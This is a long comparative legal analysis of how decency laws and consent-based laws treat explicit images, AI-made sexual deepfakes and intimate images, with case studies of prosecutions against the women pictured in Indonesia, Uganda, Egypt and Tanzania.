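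In 2014, Japan's Supreme Court held that people who run a website distribute obscene data when their server automatically sends files to customers who ask for them. An image model that returns a picture on request works in much the same way.

### Images of invented people

None of these offences requires a real person in the picture, so all of them can apply to image 4, the explicit picture of an invented adult.

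| Law | What it punishes | Standard | Explicit picture of an invented adult | Consent of the person shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, obscenity law under *Miller* | Mainly distribution and public display | Local community standards, with a test of serious value | Covered if it fails all three parts of the test | No defence |
| Indonesia, Article 407 | Making for others, distributing, providing | Standards of society at that time and place | Covered | No defence |
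| India, section 67 | Publishing or transmitting electronically | Community standards | Covered if obscene | No defence |
| Japan, Article 175 | Distribution, public display, possession for sale | Sexual shame and good sexual morals | Covered if obscene | No defence |

Japan has gone furthest in applying its law to such pictures. Its courts convicted the publisher of an explicit manga in 2004, which established that a drawing can be obscene. In April 2025, Tokyo police arrested four people on suspicion of selling posters of AI-generated nude women. In the United States, by contrast, prosecutors now rarely bring obscenity cases over material that shows only adults.

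Sriram (2026) argues in *Deepfakes Consent and the Law* that India's existing statutes deal inadequately with AI-made sexual images. But she is concerned with protecting women in deepfakes, and section 67 can apply to a deepfake without protecting the woman in it.

### The case for these laws

Supporters of these laws can point out that elected legislatures passed most of them. Indonesia's Constitutional Court relied on this in 2020, when it rejected a challenge to the Pornography Law by a woman jailed under it. The court's *Pornography Law Not Prejudiced against Gender, Court Rejects Petition* (2020) reports that the judges held that the legislature decides criminal penalties and that limits on basic rights need the approval of the people's representatives. A foreign company that overrides such a law because its staff find it backward has no comparable mandate.

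There is also some evidence of public demand. DPR RI's *Kajian Akademik Pemantauan Pelaksanaan Undang Undang Nomor 44 Tahun 2008 tentang Pornografi* (2023) cites 1,142,010 complaints about pornographic content to Indonesia's communications ministry between September 2021 and March 2022, more than for any other type of content. The figure counts complaints, not people, and doesn't show how many complainants came across the material against their will.

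Unwilling viewers have a strong claim to protection. Marvin Miller mailed sexually explicit brochures to a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager opened the envelope with his mother beside him. A consent-based law would not have protected them if every model had agreed to pose.

A morality-based law can also be easier to enforce, because the police can act on a deepfake without finding the woman in it or asking her to testify about what she agreed to. A local standard also lets a conservative town and a liberal city have different rules, which supporters could fairly call a form of pluralism.

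These arguments justify some parts of the crime better than others. On Feinberg's account of offence, protecting unwilling viewers is mainly a reason to restrict advertising and public display. Democratic approval is a reason for outsiders to respect a legislature's decision, but it is a weaker reason when the legislature defines the crime by "decency" and leaves the police to decide what that means.

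Advising officials to apply such words carefully may not help much. *Protecting Online Speech in Indonesia* (Budiman, Rahmawati and colleagues, 2025) examined 73 cases under other vague provisions of the Electronic Information and Transactions Law, on defamation and hate speech. The researchers concluded that official guidelines should have exempted more than 90% of the cases from prosecution, yet police and prosecutors did not dismiss most of them. The study did not cover decency cases, but many of the same officials handle those.

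### When the person shown is the offender

An offence defined by content and distribution applies to anyone who distributes the content, including the person pictured. Section 67 in India does not require a public audience, so it covers a woman who sends an explicit photograph of herself to one partner, if a court finds the photograph obscene. It applies equally to an ex-partner who later posts the photograph to thousands of strangers. In Japan, the artist Megumi Igarashi emailed supporters a 3D scan of her own genitals. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld her fine for distributing obscene data, an offence that does not depend on whether the person depicted consented.

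Indonesian law goes further and makes it a crime to appear in pornography. Article 8 of the Pornography Law forbids anyone to become the "object or model" of pornographic content deliberately or *atas persetujuan dirinya*, "with one's own consent". The maximum sentence, as enacted, was ten years in prison. The English version in the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Feeling Victimized, Defendant of Porn Video Case Files Judicial Review* (2020) has "deliberately or unintentionally", which would cover even a woman filmed while asleep, but it doesn't match the Indonesian text that parliament's researchers quote. The new Criminal Code does not list Article 8 among the provisions it revokes.

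Consent therefore has the opposite effect here from its effect in a consent-based law. It does not excuse the person who made the picture, and it can make the person shown a criminal. The elucidation to Article 8 exempts people who were forced or tricked into appearing. But the exemption depends on how the recording was made, so it does not protect a woman who willingly made a private video and never agreed to its release.

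The exception for private use does not clearly help her either. The Pornography Law's elucidation applies it to making pornography under Article 4, but Article 8 has no equivalent wording. A petitioner challenged the exception itself in 2021, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Elucidation to Provision on Pornographic Content for Self-Consumption Challenged* (2021), but parliament's researchers still treated it as law two years later. The woman who brought the 2020 case argued that Article 8 lets the state interfere in private life that Article 4 leaves alone, as Pujianti (2020) reports in *Petitioner of Pornography Law Strengthens Argument*. The court answered only that officials should take more care in telling perpetrators from victims. DPR RI later agreed with much of her complaint. It found that, because the two articles differ, someone who made an image purely for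 herself can become a suspect once it gets out, and it recommended writing consent into the law.

VICE's *Indonesian Law Is Making Victims of Revenge Porn Too Scared* describes victims who hesitate to go to the police because the law could be used against them, especially if they sent the pictures themselves.

A woman in a sexual deepfake is in a better position under Article 8, because she neither posed nor agreed to anything. But she may first have to convince the police that the picture is fake, which will get harder as image models produce more realistic pictures.

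## How do consent-based laws define the offence, and what do they miss?

Under a consent-based law, a prosecutor usually has to prove more than lack of consent. The picture must be of a kind the law covers, and the defendant must have done something the law forbids, which often means sharing the picture and not just making it. Some laws also require proof that the defendant caused harm or meant to.

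Most consent-based laws protect only "intimate" images, which show nudity or sexual activity. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have such laws, and Indonesia added one, Law 12/2022 on sexual violence, to its decency laws. Wider laws protect any recognisable likeness, whatever the person is wearing. France has laws of both kinds, and Denmark's government has proposed a law of the wider kind for AI imitations.

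### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people online without their consent. An image is intimate if it shows uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus, a female nipple, or sexually explicit conduct, so the Act doesn't cover a fabricated picture of a woman in a bikini.

Authentic images and sexual deepfakes fall under separate offences. To convict someone over a deepfake of an adult, a prosecutor has to prove all of the following:

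1. A reasonable person could not tell the picture, viewed as a whole, from an authentic one.
2. The defendant knowingly published it online without the consent of the person shown.
3. She had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting.
4. What it depicts is not a matter of public concern.
5. The defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause her psychological, financial or reputational harm.

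The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud and coercion. A woman who agreed to have a picture made, or sent it to one person, has not agreed to its publication. The Act also exempts anyone who publishes an intimate picture of herself. Indonesia's Article 8 offers neither protection to a woman who willingly made a private video.

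Making a deepfake is not an offence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* points out that the Act does not define "publish". It is therefore unclear whether the provider of an image model publishes a deepfake by returning it only to the user who asked for it.

The first condition may leave another gap, because a defendant could argue that a visible "AI-generated" label lets a reasonable person tell the picture from an authentic one. Rana Ayyub's case suggests that such labels do little to help the victim.

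The third condition could exclude the people who need the law most. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, warns of a reading under which anyone who has shared intimate content publicly or commercially loses protection, even for an image that someone else made or spread without their consent. Sex workers and adult performers would then have no protection against deepfakes. The wording seems to allow a court to avoid this by asking whether the person had exposed what the particular image shows.

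A separate part of the Act has applied to online platforms since May 2026. Anyone shown in an intimate image can send a signed request for its removal, and the platform must take it down within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Victims have no express right to sue under the Act, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General. They can sue over authentic images under a 2022 federal law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers deepfakes.

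### Sharing and creating in England and Wales

English law is simpler to apply. Since January 2024, the Sexual Offences Act has made it a crime to share an intimate picture of someone without their consent, unless the defendant reasonably believed they consented. Prosecutors need not prove harm or motive for the basic offence. The maximum sentence rises to two years if the defendant wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification.

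The English definition of an intimate image is wider than the American one. It includes images of people in their underwear or see-through clothing, or using the toilet. It also covers any fabricated picture that looks like a photograph.

Since February 2026, it has also been a crime to create such a picture of an adult without her consent, or to ask someone else to create it. The maker need not show it to anyone. English law therefore matches Benn's view of the secret deepfake, except that a defendant who proves a reasonable excuse is not guilty.

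According to a table of national laws in Chayn's report on Pakistan, a platform that fails to prevent and remove intimate images shared without consent also risks a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The EU directive and the ban on nudification apps

The European Union has acted against people who spread sexual deepfakes and, separately, against companies whose systems make them. Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to criminalise making intimate material available to the public without the consent of the person shown, if this is likely to cause them serious harm. States have until 14 June 2027 to put it into national law. According to Chayn's table, Germany still has no dedicated offence, and its prosecutors rely on a combination of other laws.

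The directive does not cover a deepfake that its maker keeps or sends only to a friend. Its clause on fabricated material refers to people who appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities. A photo of a woman standing at a bus stop, altered only to make her look naked, may not meet that description. The directive sets minimum rules, so member states can close these gaps in their own laws, but neighbouring countries may then define the crime differently.

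The ban on nudification apps covers some of what the directive misses. It applies to AI systems that generate realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexual activity. It applies even if nobody shares the picture, and regulators do not have to show that it harmed anyone. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover generating or altering that particular picture, so someone who once agreed to let a company use her photographs has not consented to a sexual image of her.

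The ban allows image 1, the explicit picture of an adult who agreed. Under the recitals, which explain the European Union's regulation, a provider whose system is meant for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. The recitals also place image 4 outside the ban, because no identifiable person appears in it. AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), a policy brief published three months before the regulation passed, had called for a precise definition of consent and the exclusion of non-existent persons, both of which are in the final text.

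The ban does not cover pictures that reveal no intimate parts, including most pictures of people in swimwear. It also often does not cover the users who make sexual deepfakes, because it applies to "deployers" of AI systems, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who uses an app on his phone at home to undress a colleague in a photograph does not breach the ban, although the app's provider may. Whether he has committed a crime depends on national law.

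### Article 16 of the UN convention

Article 16 of the UN Cybercrime Convention, which the worldwide count of national laws uses as its benchmark, sets a low standard. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires states to criminalise sharing an intimate image without consent, but not making one. A state may also choose to punish only people who intended to cause harm.

It is also unclear whether Article 16 covers deepfakes. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, note that the convention's wording is technologically neutral, so it can apply to conduct involving AI if the elements of an offence are met. Sexual deepfakes may not meet them. Article 16 defines an intimate image as a "visual recording" of a person "made by any means", which seems broad enough to include a deepfake, but the image must also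 have been "private at the time of the recording", and nobody recorded the scene a deepfake shows.

The convention is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries have signed it but only three have ratified it, out of the 40 required. The United States has not signed, although its TAKE IT DOWN Act would probably satisfy Article 16.

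Governments are already discussing an additional protocol. Brazil has raised technology-facilitated violence against women and children, while Russia and China have proposed long lists of new crimes that include some uses of AI. Anjum and Abdalla argue that states should first show which conduct existing law fails to cover. The doubt about whether Article 16 covers deepfakes looks like such a gap, and amending a definition would be a much smaller step than adopting the Russian or Chinese proposals.

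### France and Denmark

Article 226-1 of the French criminal code punishes anyone who violates another person's privacy by recording or transmitting an image of her in a private place without her consent. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a €45,000 fine, or two years and €60,000 if the offender is her current or former partner. French officials interpret "private place" broadly, and Blum-Dumontet of Chayn reports that their examples include holidays, family gatherings and even sporting events. In the street, a photographer needs consent if the picture singles out one identifiable person. Consent covers only the use it was given for, so a picture cleared for a Facebook group cannot go into an advertisement.

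As a criminal law, though, Article 226-1 is narrower than this guidance suggests. The code presumes that a person consented if she could see what the photographer was doing and did not object when she could have. In March 2016, France's highest court overturned the conviction of a man who had posted a nude photograph of his former partner online. She had agreed to let him take it, and the judges held that the article did not punish publishing such a picture. The article protected clothed people at parties but did not cover the most familiar kind of intimate-image abuse. Parliament added a specific offence for sexual images later that year, but it does not apply when a man shares an ordinary photograph that his ex-partner once let him take, though she may still have a civil claim.

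Article 226-8 forbids sharing a deepfake of someone without her consent unless it is obviously fabricated or labelled as such. In 2024, France added a separate offence for sexual deepfakes, with no exception for labelled images. French law therefore treats a label as enough to make an ordinary deepfake harmless, but not a sexual one, which seems right for most viewers. A label may do less for the woman in image 3 if her relatives don't believe it or don't care.

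Denmark has not yet passed its law. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the government introduced a bill in October 2026. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Stampe has a personal reason for supporting it, since someone once turned a picture of her into a video without her consent. Denmark missed two earlier target dates, in March and July 2026, and some accounts still describe the Danish right as if it already existed or were about to take effect.

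The earlier draft would have amended Denmark's Copyright Act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it would have required a person's consent before anyone could make available a realistic digital imitation of that person, until 50 years after their death. Victims could then have used the EU's existing procedures for reporting illegal content to platforms. The draft protected foreigners as well as Danes. But it covered only digital imitations, so it would not have applied to a genuine photograph of a woman without her headscarf.

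Copyright is an odd basis for a right to one's own likeness, because it normally belongs to whoever made a picture, not the person in it. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) warns that treating a face or voice as intellectual property could make the right to it transferable. An aspiring actor might then sign away control of her likeness in a standard contract. The EU's ban on nudification apps would still require her explicit consent to any sexual image, but it does not cover other uses of her face.

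### How Chayn studied harm from non-explicit images

Chayn and Blum-Dumontet both recommend the French and Danish approach, based on Chayn's interviews. The researchers spoke in English, Urdu and Punjabi to people from every major region of Pakistan and from communities in Britain, Canada, Germany, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait. Participants included students, celebrities, sex workers, transgender women and members of religious minorities, from both liberal and conservative backgrounds. Chayn avoids the phrase "intimate image abuse" because one of its aims was to find out what "intimate" means in Pakistan.

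It found no fixed meaning. Women from similar backgrounds drew the line in different places, depending on the household they grew up in. A video of someone dancing at a wedding may have no consequences for a man but could be catastrophic for a woman. For a transgender woman, photographs from before her transition can be as dangerous as explicit ones. Members of religious minorities feared that someone would use their pictures to accuse them of blasphemy.

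Participants also described harm to people who were not in the picture. Fathers could not work, sisters lost marriage prospects, and neighbours shunned mothers. Some families paid blackmailers life-changing sums because going to the authorities seemed too dangerous. This harm to families makes it harder for a woman to ask for help, since telling her family about the picture can set off the punishment she fears.

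The official definition of abuse hindered those who sought help. Platforms dismissed their reports because the images were not sexual, and officials told some women that their pictures were not explicit enough to act on. Others got results by persistently contacting Pakistan's cybercrime agency or with help from women's organisations.

Chayn worked with local support organisations, which probably brought in women who would not have spoken to strangers, but people who know such organisations may differ from those who don't. Chayn also campaigns for the kind of law its findings support, so it helps that Batool separately reached a similar conclusion from 32 interviews. The pictures in that study included couples holding hands, women in jeans and sleeveless tops, and ordinary photographs to which someone had added heart emojis or insulting comments.

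The problem also occurs in Britain, where a stalker posted Charlotte Hooper's ordinary selfies on pornographic websites and men wrote explicit comments about them. English intimate-image law did not cover the selfies, although other offences, such as stalking, can cover this kind of conduct.

Consent-based laws in the West can also protect people less than laws elsewhere. Chayn retells the story of Huma, whose husband secretly recorded her for ten years as they moved from Pakistan to Saudi Arabia and then the United States. In an American custody case, he showed a montage of her worst moments. The court could admit it because state law let one party to a conversation record it without the other's knowledge. According to Chayn, his recordings would have been illegal in Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

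### Offenders who meant no harm

Critics have long objected to laws that require proof of intent to cause distress, such as the one England had from 2015 until 2024. Under that law, a man who posted his ex-girlfriend's pictures to sell them or to impress his friends could say he had never expected her to find out. Chayn's interviews suggest that this defence would not be rare. Among the uses of image-based abuse, Chayn identified sexual gratification and financial extortion, neither of which requires any wish to distress the person shown.

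The British government's first draft of its offence of creating sexual deepfakes required prosecutors to prove an intent to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or a purpose of sexual gratification. Members of the House of Lords, led by Charlotte Owen, objected, and the final offence depends on consent instead.

One argument for requiring intent is that it reserves prison for people who set out to hurt someone and spares a person who thoughtlessly forwards a picture. But the English sharing offence achieves much the same result by requiring no particular motive for the basic crime and reserving the heavier sentence for worse motives. The American Act takes a middle course by accepting actual harm in place of intent, but a prosecutor still has to prove that harm, which may mean asking the victim to testify about her mental health, job and reputation.

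### Satire and news

In July 2025, the American cartoon *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic deepfake of President Trump walking naked through a desert, made without his consent. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the exclusion for matters of public concern would probably protect anyone who posted the clip. The EU's ban on nudification apps has no such exclusion and no exception for satire. A studio that used AI to make the scene in Europe would have to rely on the ban's exclusion for cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, which might apply because part of the president's body had eyes and could talk. That exclusion would probably not cover more realistic satire.

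Defenders of a strict rule can reply that satirists have other ways to mock a politician, and that women in politics are often targeted with sexual deepfakes whose makers call them jokes. AlgorithmWatch describes a silencing effect that discourages women from taking part in democracy, so a general exception for humour could reduce political speech. A court can instead consider public interest case by case, as the English defence of reasonable excuse allows, but then people can't know in advance which jokes are legal.

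The American removal procedure threatens news reporting more than the criminal offence does. Some of the photographs that exposed torture at the Abu Ghraib prison showed naked detainees. Publishing them would not be an offence, because they are plainly a matter of public concern. But the removal procedure has no exception for public concern, so a recognisable detainee could require a social network to delete the pictures within 48 hours. The Act protects platforms from liability if they remove too much in good faith, and it gives the person who posted a picture no way to contest its removal. News sites that choose their own content are generally exempt, but much of their audience finds them through social networks.

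Laws that protect every likeness need more exceptions because they forbid more. France exempts pictures that show news events or public demonstrations, inform the public about officials doing their jobs, or have historical value. The Danish draft exempted caricature, satire, parody and criticism of power, unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously harm someone's rights or essential interests.

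Such exceptions do not always protect the press. Article 226-1 also covers private conversations. In 2013 a French court used privacy law to order the news site Mediapart to take down secret recordings from the home of the L'Oréal heiress Liliane Bettencourt. The recordings had fed a political scandal, but the European Court of Human Rights later found that the order did not violate freedom of expression. This restriction on the press is a drawback of the wider design, and Blum-Dumontet's case for it would be stronger if it addressed such rulings.

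### Whose idea of intimacy?

Chayn's main criticism is that "intimate" means nudity and sex only because lawmakers in Western countries assumed so. The evidence supports this as a description of most laws, although France shows that not all Western countries share the assumption. The *Adult Online Harms National Response Model* from SWGfL, the charity Chayn credits for the country counts, lists "culturally sensitive content" among the problems that victims need support with but legislation may not cover.

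Deciding what should replace the definition is harder. People must be able to tell beforehand whether an act is a crime, but Chayn itself found that intimacy has no fixed meaning, so a longer list would be hard to write. Australia's clause on religious and cultural dress, for instance, does not help a woman whose family punishes her over a picture of her laughing beside a male classmate.

Chayn avoids the need for a list by making consent decisive for every picture of an identifiable person. That would protect all the women it interviewed, but it would also cover many harmless photographs, such as those of friends at parties. A narrower law could punish only people who share a picture when they know, or should know, that it exposes the person shown to serious harm. This requirement would add little to a law about nude images, where the harm is usually obvious, but it could keep a law about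 ordinary pictures from covering harmless ones.

Lawmakers could instead keep the crime narrow and make images easier to remove. Blum-Dumontet reports that survivors mainly want the picture gone and that a platform's reporting form is often the only remedy they try. Deleting a harmless party photograph by mistake is a much smaller wrong than imprisoning someone for it. Chayn wants platforms to suspend a reported image while they review the report, and to remove it if the person shown did not consent.

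Chayn also wants platforms to accept reports from third parties, which would help women who cannot safely report for themselves. But a father or husband could use the same form to remove a photograph that the woman chose to publish. The TAKE IT DOWN Act addresses this risk by allowing requests only from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them. A wider removal right would need the same condition, or families could use it to enforce the dress codes it is meant to protect women from.

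### The laws applied to the four example images

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Image 1: explicit, real adult who agreed | Image 2: sexual deepfake without agreement | Image 3: no nudity, but exposes her | Image 4: explicit, invented adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force | Allows | Forbids publishing it, but not making it | Not covered | Not covered |
| English offences of sharing and creating | In force | Allows | Forbids making, requesting and sharing it | Not covered | Not covered |
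| EU Directive 2024/1385 | States must comply by June 2027 | Allows | Forbids making it public if serious harm is likely; unclear for nudity without sexual activity | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Allows with explicit consent | Forbids systems meant to make it, or without adequate safeguards against it | Not covered | Not covered |
| French criminal code | In force | Allows | Forbids sharing it | Forbids some photographs taken in private places, and sharing deceptive, unlabelled deepfakes | Not covered |
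| Danish likeness right | Bill brought forward in October 2026 | Would allow | Would forbid sharing it | Would forbid sharing realistic imitations, but not genuine photographs | Not covered |
| UN convention, Article 16 | Not in force | Allows | Requires a ban on sharing, if "recording" includes deepfakes | Not covered | Not covered |

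## How have decency laws been used against the people in the images?

Morality-based laws can lead to charges against the woman in a picture, because they forbid a kind of material and she has often made, kept or sent some of it herself. Consent-based laws rarely have this effect, though they leave some women without a remedy. Authorities have used morality-based laws against people in intimate images, or against women who had complained of abuse, in Indonesia, Uganda, Egypt, Tanzania and the United States, though the legal route to the charge differed each time.

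### Baiq Nuril's audio recording

The best-known Indonesian case involved an audio recording that Baiq Nuril Maknun made of a phone call. It is relevant to images because prosecutors charged her under Article 27(1), the former ban on electronic content "violating decency", which covered both sounds and pictures.

Nuril worked at a state high school in Mataram, on the island of Lombok. Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne blog, recounts that the headmaster, Haji Muslim, told her graphic details of his reported affair with a married colleague, although she said she did not want to hear them. Another colleague then suspected Nuril of having an affair with the headmaster. In August 2014 Nuril recorded one of the conversations with him and played it to her husband and that colleague, to prove the harassment and clear her name.

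A friend, Imam Mudawin, passed the recording to the city's education office and to other people, according to Fardy and Kaprisma in *The Amnesty Case of Baiq Nuril*. The headmaster lost his post and reported Nuril, but not Mudawin, to the police. She spent a month in detention before the Mataram District Court acquitted her on 26 July 2017, because she had not distributed or transmitted the recording or made it accessible. Prosecutors appealed, and the Supreme Court convicted her on 26 September 2018. It sentenced her to six months in prison and fined her 500 million rupiah, then about US$34,000.

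A prosecutor needed to prove only one of those three acts, and the Supreme Court's order lists them all, joined by "and/or". Fardy and Kaprisma report that the judges thought Nuril had transmitted the recording, although the evidence at trial was that someone else had transferred it. Under the offence, it was irrelevant that the indecent words were the headmaster's or that Nuril had recorded them to stop him. The judges did consider the shame that he and his family had suffered, and they ordered that the CD of the recording be returned to him.

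The Supreme Court refused to review the case on 4 July 2019. Nuril did not believe she had committed a crime, so she asked for an amnesty rather than a pardon. An amnesty implies no guilt but requires the president to consult parliament. Joko Widodo signed it on 29 July, as Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat announced in *President Jokowi Signs Presidential Decree on Baiq Nuril’s Amnesty* (2019). Prosecutors had postponed her imprisonment after public protests, so she did not go back to prison. But she had lost her job, and her amnesty left the court's reading of Article 27(1) in place for everyone else.

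Men have been at risk too. The singer Nazril Irham, known as Ariel, went to prison after private sex videos of him spread online. Indonesia at Melbourne notes that nobody accused him of circulating them himself, and suggests he was really prosecuted for his perceived immorality.

### Uganda's Anti-Pornography Act

Ugandan authorities pursued women over pictures of themselves. The country's *Anti-Pornography Act, 2014* defined pornography to include explicit sexual activity and "any representation of the sexual parts of a person for primarily sexual excitement". Section 13 made it a crime to produce, publish, broadcast or "abet" such material, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Neither the definition nor the offence mentioned consent.

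The Act's other definitions increased the legal risk for anyone who had taken a private picture. Its definition of "broadcast" included making information available to a single person through any electronic medium, so a woman who took a nude photograph of herself and sent it to her boyfriend could have produced and broadcast pornography before he did anything wrong. Its definition of "procure" included possessing pornography or being found viewing it, so the Act also covered the people who later passed her picture around.

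The musician Desire Luzinda was the first well-known woman to face this problem. In 2014 her former lover published intimate pictures that she had shared with him, and tabloids printed them. Bigirwa describes in *Twice Shamed* (2021) how the ethics minister, Simon Lokodo, ordered her arrest. The police never arrested her, but she apologised publicly to her mother, her daughter and her fans. Meanwhile, social media users reposted the pictures and made a game of imitating them, and in doing so many probably broke section 13 more clearly than she had.

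Enforcement became more organised after the government appointed a Pornography Control Committee in 2016. In June 2018 the committee issued arrest warrants for eight people. Bigirwa writes that most of them were women whose nude pictures others had shared without their consent. The CNN report she relies on, which Citizen Digital republished as *Naked selfies. Blackmail. Then it got worse*, describes three such women, so the published evidence may not support "most".

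One of the three was the model Judith Heard. In 2013 a blackmailer demanded $3,000 to keep stolen nude photographs of her private. She did not pay, and the pictures appeared online. They circulated again in May 2018, and the police arrested her. She said that the pictures came from a stolen phone or laptop and that she had never sent them to anyone. According to African Feminism, a website that has published interviews with several of the women, she was charged with producing pornographic material, which did not require prosecutors to show that she had leaked anything.

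The case then stalled while the police looked for the stolen devices. A police spokesman admitted that without them the case was likely to be "very weak". Hemery and McCool report in *'I want to stand up for every woman experiencing abuse'* that Heard was on bail in 2019 with no court date. She was still contesting the case in 2020, according to APC, an international network of digital-rights groups. By then she had been a suspect for about two years without a trial. In 2018 a court sent another woman, a 23-year-old student, to prison on remand over a sexual video, as CIPESA, a Ugandan internet policy centre, reports in *Countering Nonconsensual Sharing of Intimate Images*.

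The committee's chair, Annette Kezaabu, told reporters that a woman can be a victim and a perpetrator at once. She asked why Esther Akol, a police officer whose partly nude picture had spread online, had taken the photograph. A defender of the Act could make a serious argument that punishing people for taking intimate pictures might protect women in the long run, because thieves and former lovers would have fewer pictures to leak.

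But Akol said that she hadn't taken the picture. According to the police, she blamed an ex-boyfriend for making it with Photoshop. This kind of deterrence can't protect a woman from a fabricated picture, because her behavior doesn't affect whether someone fabricates it. Kezaabu also promised to pursue the perpetrator if a woman could prove that she was a victim of revenge porn. That puts the burden on the woman to show that she did not send a file.

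The comedian Martha Kagimba Kemigisha, known as Martha Kay, avoided arrest. A man who had her stolen phones extorted money from her for months and then posted her pictures. When the committee wanted to question her, the police told her they could not arrest her because she had registered a case as a victim. They later arrested two men. Prosecutors charged the men with robbery and cyberstalking, not pornography, so the Anti-Pornography Act did not help her.

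### What Uganda's Constitutional Court struck down

Women's organisations, a press freedom group and several individuals challenged the Act in 2014. The Constitutional Court decided the case, *Centre for Domestic Violence Prevention v Attorney General*, on 13 August 2021. All five judges agreed to strike down four sections: the definition of pornography, the committee's powers, the offence itself and the provision on search and arrest warrants. Onyango & Company Advocates, who represented the petitioners, explain in *Constitutional Court Annuls Anti-Pornography Law* that nobody in Uganda can now be prosecuted for pornography under the Act.

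The court's reasons were narrower than some accounts of the victory suggest. The fullest report, *Constitutional court quashes pornography offence* in the Ugandan newspaper The Independent, describes the lead judgment by Justice Frederick Egonda-Ntende. He found that the Act did not define an "indecent show", but he rejected the argument that "sexual parts" and "primarily sexual excitement" were also vague. His main objection was that the government had not shown what harm pornography did. It had only hinted at harm to women and children, and he saw no rational connection between protecting them and banning all pornography. He therefore found that the Act restricted free expression without justification. Hart had made much the same demand for evidence in his reply to Devlin.

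*How We Won* (Rosa, 2021) reports that Justice Elizabeth Musoke added that criminalising pornography violated privacy. The reported reasoning does not rest on the treatment of women like Heard. A future parliament could presumably draft a more precise ban, support it with evidence of harm, and still treat the woman in a leaked picture as a producer of pornography.

The ruling also means that a man who leaks his ex-girlfriend's pictures can no longer face a pornography charge. The 2014 Act had repealed an older offence of trafficking in obscene publications, and the court did not create an offence of sharing intimate images without consent. Some lawyers hoped that a Sexual Offences Bill would help victims by punishing people who sent sexual material. Parliament passed the bill in May 2021, but President Yoweri Museveni sent it back. The bill would also have reinforced the criminalisation of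 gay sex and sex work, and unless carefully drafted, its ban on sending sexual material could have covered a woman's picture of herself.

Not all Ugandan feminists wanted the Act gone. Susan Baluka, a lawyer who worked on the campaign against it, told Rosa that some women's groups considered it suitable for "promoting a moral society" and that some influential organisations refused to join the petition. So the dispute was among Ugandan women, not simply between Ugandan morality and foreign liberalism.

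### Egypt's prosecutions over "family values"

Article 25 of Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law punishes anyone who violates the family principles and values of Egyptian society, which it does not define. The same article forbids publishing material that invades a person's privacy without their consent. In several cases, prosecutors used the morality-based offence against women who might have needed the protection of the consent-based one.

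From April 2020, Egyptian authorities prosecuted women who were popular on TikTok. Amnesty International's *Survivors of sexual violence and online abuse among prosecuted women TikTok influencers* counted ten arrests in the first months. Courts had already sentenced four of the women to two or three years in prison. Amnesty examined legal documents from five of the cases and interviewed lawyers and relatives.

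Menna Abdelaziz, aged 18, appeared on Instagram in May 2020 with a bruised face and said that men had raped, beaten and filmed her. She had already tried to report this at a police station, but officers sent her to another one. Four days after the broadcast, security forces arrested her along with six men she had accused. According to her lawyer, prosecutors questioned her for almost eight hours and used the men's statements to accuse her of violating family values and "inciting debauchery". They dropped the case against her that September.

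In two other cases, prosecutors used leaked pictures as evidence against women who had reported the leaks. Mawada el-Adham had reported in 2019 that someone had stolen her phone and leaked photographs from it. The police asked her why she had taken them. A year later, prosecutors presented 17 of her photographs to show that she was indecent. Manar Samy had complained in 2018 that her ex-husband had published intimate pictures from their marriage to blackmail her over custody of their daughter. Prosecutors used private photographs against her too, and in July 2020 a court sentenced her to three years in prison and a fine of about US$19,000.

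These cases are less direct than the Ugandan ones because the charges largely concerned videos the women had posted themselves, and the leaked pictures served as supporting evidence. But a law that punishes offences against "values" makes a woman's private conduct relevant, so a stolen photograph can count against her no matter who released it.

In January 2021 a Cairo court cancelled el-Adham's prison sentence on appeal, but five months later another court gave her six years for human trafficking, on the theory that she and another influencer had exploited girls by encouraging them to make videos for money. In the summer of 2025 police began another round of arrests, detaining a string of TikTok creators and often accusing them of money laundering as well. By then the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, a human rights group, had counted at least 151 people prosecuted over family values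 in five years. That total includes men and doesn't show how many of the accused had first been victims of a leak.

### "Causing" publication in Tanzania

Tanzanian law punishes both publishing pornography online and "causing" its publication. The minimum penalty is a fine of 20 million shillings, around £6,900, or three years in prison, according to Chibelushi's report for the British broadcaster ITV, *Why women in Tanzania face jail when their naked pictures are leaked*. The word "causing" is clearly meant to let prosecutors charge someone who gets another person to upload the material. Read loosely, it also covers a woman who took a picture and sent it to her boyfriend, since he could not have published it otherwise.

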